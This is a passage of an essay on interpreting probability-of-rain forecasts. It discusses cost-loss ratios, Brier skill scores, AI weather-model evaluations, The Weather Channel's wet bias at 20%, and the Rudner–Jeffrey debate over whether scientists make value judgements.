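Meteorologists who want a single ranking often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. On this score, the first forecaster improves on the long-run frequency by 4.8% and the second by 3.6%, so the first ranks higher. But Richardson explains that this percentage, the Brier skill score, equals the overall value of the forecasts to a group of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A group of users who all had Ben's ratio would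 rank the two forecasters the other way round. Richardson adds that low ratios are probably more common than high ones, so an even spread isn't a good guess.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses a related score as its headline measure. ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* describes it as the same kind of average over users, also taken over every possible weather threshold, such as more than 5 mm of rain in a day. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained Google DeepMind's FGN weather model to minimize the measure behind this score directly.

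So an assumption about users does affect the forecast, but only because real models are imperfect and engineers have to decide which errors to work hardest to remove. Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating exactly the probability she believes. If she could work out the correct probability of rain, she would publish the same number for a town of Anns as for a town of Bens.

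### Recent weather models

*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) applies relative value to forecasts of unusually warm and unusually cold temperatures. The researchers compared a single forecast with an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts that differ slightly from one another, so that the share of them predicting an event can serve as its probability. The figures below are the highest values that any user could get:

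| | Single forecast | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| One day ahead | 0.47 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Ten days ahead | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.27 |

The ensemble was also useful to people with a wider range of ratios. One day ahead, the single forecast of unusual warmth had some value for ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble for ratios between 0.01 and 0.71. Someone with Ann's or Ben's ratio could have used either, but someone with the raisin grower's ratio of 0.03 would have needed the ensemble.

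These results are about temperature, and rain is harder. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that its models struggled to provide any value for rain when the cost-loss ratio was below 0.01. People in that position can protect themselves for less than 1% of what they stand to lose, and they might be expected to care most about the forecast.

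Researchers also differ over how much to assume about the user. The evaluation of the transformers assumes that people act when the stated probability exceeds their ratio. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which covers rain in the next six hours, tries every available threshold for each ratio and keeps the best result. Its scores therefore reflect how useful a model's probabilities could be to people who had studied the model's record and learned which ones to act on, something most people deciding whether to carry an umbrella have not done.

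### An umbrella symbol at 30%

Suppose a weather app replaces the number with a picture of an umbrella, which appears whenever the chance of rain is 30% or more. On a day with exactly a 30% chance, Ann and Ben both see the umbrella. Taking one lowers Ann's expected loss from 3 to 2 but raises Ben's from 1.5 to 2.

The app's designers have in effect given everyone a cost-loss ratio of 0.3. This doesn't fit Ann perfectly either, because at 25% the app shows her no umbrella and she loses 2.5 on average by leaving hers at home. The designers could lower the threshold to 20%, which would suit Ann exactly but mislead Ben on more days, or raise it to 40%, which would mislead Ben on fewer days and Ann on more. Research into the weather can't help them choose because, as Richardson puts it, nobody can pick a suitable threshold without knowing the user's ratio.

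A public warning sometimes needs a single threshold. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith discuss the British early warnings of severe weather, which forecasters issued when the probability reached 60%. That looks much too high on the ordinary cost-loss analysis, because protection is usually cheap compared with the damage from a severe storm, but people may stop listening after too many false alarms. Roulston and Smith calculate that the best threshold is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 58%, if protection costs very little and the share of people who heed a warning equals the threshold for issuing it. This result is close to the official figure, but it depends on a formula for compliance that they chose for its simplicity.

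Their calculation shows that a forecaster can have good reasons for a threshold. But to get one, she has to assume a great deal that lies outside meteorology, including what the public stands to lose and how it will react.

If forecasters publish the number instead, people may not know what to do with it. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested this in three experiments published in 2012. Participants played the manager of a road-maintenance company and decided each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and ice on unsalted roads brought a $6,000 penalty, so a manager who wanted to save money should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above about 17%. All the participants saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature. Some also saw how uncertain it was, and others received advice like that in a weather warning.

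Participants who saw the uncertainty made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature. They salted more often when it was worth it, held back more often when it wasn't, and trusted the forecast more. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, participants who saw only the temperature became reluctant to act. Seeing the uncertainty as well reduced this reluctance.

So people can combine a probability with a cost and a loss, even when the right threshold is as low as 17%. But the experimenters gave every manager the same cost and loss, in dollars, so a single piece of advice could have been right for all of them. Ann has to work out for herself how much she minds getting soaked, and no single piece of advice could be right for both her and Ben.

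### The Weather Channel's 20%

A probability forecast isn't free of values if the forecaster adjusts the number to please the public. Many people believe that The Weather Channel did this. The evidence comes from *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008), which compared 169,163 forecasts for 42 places in the United States, collected between November 2004 and January 2006, with records of whether it rained.

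| Forecasts | Average stated chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|
| Same day, stated chance of 20% | 20% | 5.5% |
| Same day, all | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Same day, April to September | 26.2% | 17.6% |
| Same day, October to March | 21.0% | 18.1% |
| Seven days ahead, all | 19.8% | 21.2% |
| Eight days ahead, all | 26.5% | 21.3% |

The Weather Channel gave a 20% same-day chance of rain on 4,930 occasions, more often than any other figure, but it rained on only about 6% of them. Its 30% forecasts were also too high. For same-day forecasts from 40% to 90%, however, Bickel and Kim found that it rained about as often as predicted.

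An error like this can lead someone to make the wrong choice. With the folding umbrella, which costs Ann only 1 to carry, her ratio is 0.1. At a stated 20%, she takes it because she expects to lose 2 on average without it. She would actually lose only 0.55 on average, so she should have left it at home. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) measures this kind of difference between the cost people expect from a forecast and the cost they actually bear, and notes that it depends on their own costs as well as on the forecaster's errors. Ben minds a soaking half as much, so his gap at a stated 20% is half as large, and he leaves his umbrella at home either way.

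The popular explanation is that people are annoyed when it rains after a dry forecast but pleasantly surprised when the sun comes out after a forecast of rain, so a forecaster who wants to avoid complaints will exaggerate small chances of rain. Nate Silver gave this account in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. He quoted Bruce Rose, a scientist at The Weather Channel, as saying the company would probably be in trouble if its rain forecasts had no bias.

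Rose also helped Bickel and Kim understand the company's procedures, but they think the software was the cause and don't mention annoyance. The company's forecasters changed a description of the weather, such as "partly cloudy", rather than the probability itself. A program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any chance of rain up to a cutoff of 29% counted as dry. If a forecaster changed a showery day to a dry one, the program could presumably leave the probability just under the cutoff, however sure she was that it wouldn't rain.

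The data fit this story fairly well. It explains why the forecasts were inaccurate below 30% but accurate from 40% to 90%, which fear of complaints doesn't obviously explain. The stated chance of rain was also 5.2 percentage points too high on average both on the day itself and eight days ahead, although people at the company rarely edited forecasts for more than six days ahead. The Weather Channel also gave a same-day chance of zero 4,316 times, which forecasters afraid of missing rain would probably avoid.

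Fear of complaints could still have played a part. The bias was largest in the warm months, when more people have picnics, though summer forecasts were less skilful in general. Someone content with a wet bias would also have had little reason to fix the software. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, a later conference paper by Bickel, Floehr and Kim, attributes the 2008 results to the company's "forecasting policies and tools", which could include a deliberate choice. Rose's remark is evidence, since he was in a position to know, but it is only one remark in an interview. The claim that annoyance caused the bias is plausible but not well established.

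A second set of forecasts, from 2008 to 2010, looks better. The tables that accompany *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) show that when the forecast gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained 16% of the time in the western states, 18% in the central states and 17% in the southeast. These figures combine forecasts for one to nine days ahead and exclude same-day forecasts, so they don't show whether the company had corrected its worst error.

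The two explanations have different implications for the division of labour. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways a forecast can be good: it can match what the forecaster believes, match the weather, or benefit the people who use it. If the forecasters believed 5% but published 20% to avoid complaints, they deliberately failed the first test and gave Ann their own value judgement when she expected a fact about the weather, whereas bad software would involve no such judgement.

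Either way, Ann can correct the forecast if she knows its track record, by reading "20%" as 5.5%. Richardson recommends that forecasters relabel unreliable probabilities this way before publishing them. Ann can't do the same with an umbrella symbol, because it looks the same whether the chance of rain is 30% or 90%.

### Rudner and Jeffrey

Philosophers had argued about the same division of labour in the 1950s, with scientists in place of weather forecasters. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that values are part of the scientist's job. His argument runs as follows:

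1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Anyone would want much better evidence for the first, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. The judgement that deaths matter more than faulty buckles is ethical.

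A categorical weather forecast fits his argument. A forecaster who predicts "no rain" when the chance of rain is 30% has accepted a hypothesis that is false on three such days in ten, and has decided, perhaps without noticing, that it is tolerable for Ann to get soaked on those days.

Richard Jeffrey's 1956 reply, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first premise. Jeffrey argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do with those probabilities. One hypothesis can bear on many decisions. A batch of polio vaccine may be safe enough to give to animals but not to children. How bad a mistake about its safety would be depends on who receives it, so there is no single answer to whether the scientist should accept that it is safe. Thompson had made much the same complaint about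 "rain" and "no rain".

Rudner anticipated this reply and answered it in his original paper. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has a probability of 30% is accepting a second hypothesis, that the probability is 30%. The evidence for the second hypothesis isn't conclusive either, so the scientist still has to decide when it is good enough, and that decision still depends on how bad a mistake would be.

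A defender of Jeffrey can say that this confuses having a degree of belief with having a belief about that degree. Ann can be 30% confident of rain without first accepting the sentence "My evidence supports a confidence of 30%," which she may never have thought about. That seems right, and without an answer like this, Rudner's argument would apply again to the probability that the probability is 30%, and so on.

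But the answer is about what a scientist thinks, and Ann can use only what the forecaster publishes. To publish a number, the forecaster has to make several decisions that the evidence doesn't settle. The Weather Channel rounded its probabilities to the nearest 10%, which does little harm to Ann or Ben but makes a 1% chance look the same as a 4% chance to a raisin grower who should act once the chance of rain reaches 3%. Bickel and Kim counted less than a hundredth of an inch as no rain, which is sensible for people deciding whether to carry an umbrella but might not be for someone painting a fence.

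These choices affect how useful the number is, and to whom. Unlike the symbol, they don't settle whether Ann should carry an umbrella. Once they are made, anyone can check the forecasts against the rain gauge without knowing what Ann wants. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore still applies to the number itself, though Rudner's point holds for the work that goes into producing it.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the correct chance of rain tomorrow is equally likely to be 15% or 25%, and that another hour's work would tell her which. If she stops now, she should publish 20%, which is an honest summary of what she knows. Ann is indifferent at 20%, so she loses 2 on average whether or not she carries an umbrella. With the extra hour's work, Ann would leave her umbrella at home at 15% and carry it at 25%, and her average loss would fall to 1.75. Ben would leave his at home in both cases, so he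 would gain nothing. Whether the forecaster should work the extra hour depends on how many of her readers are like Ann and on what else she could do with the time.
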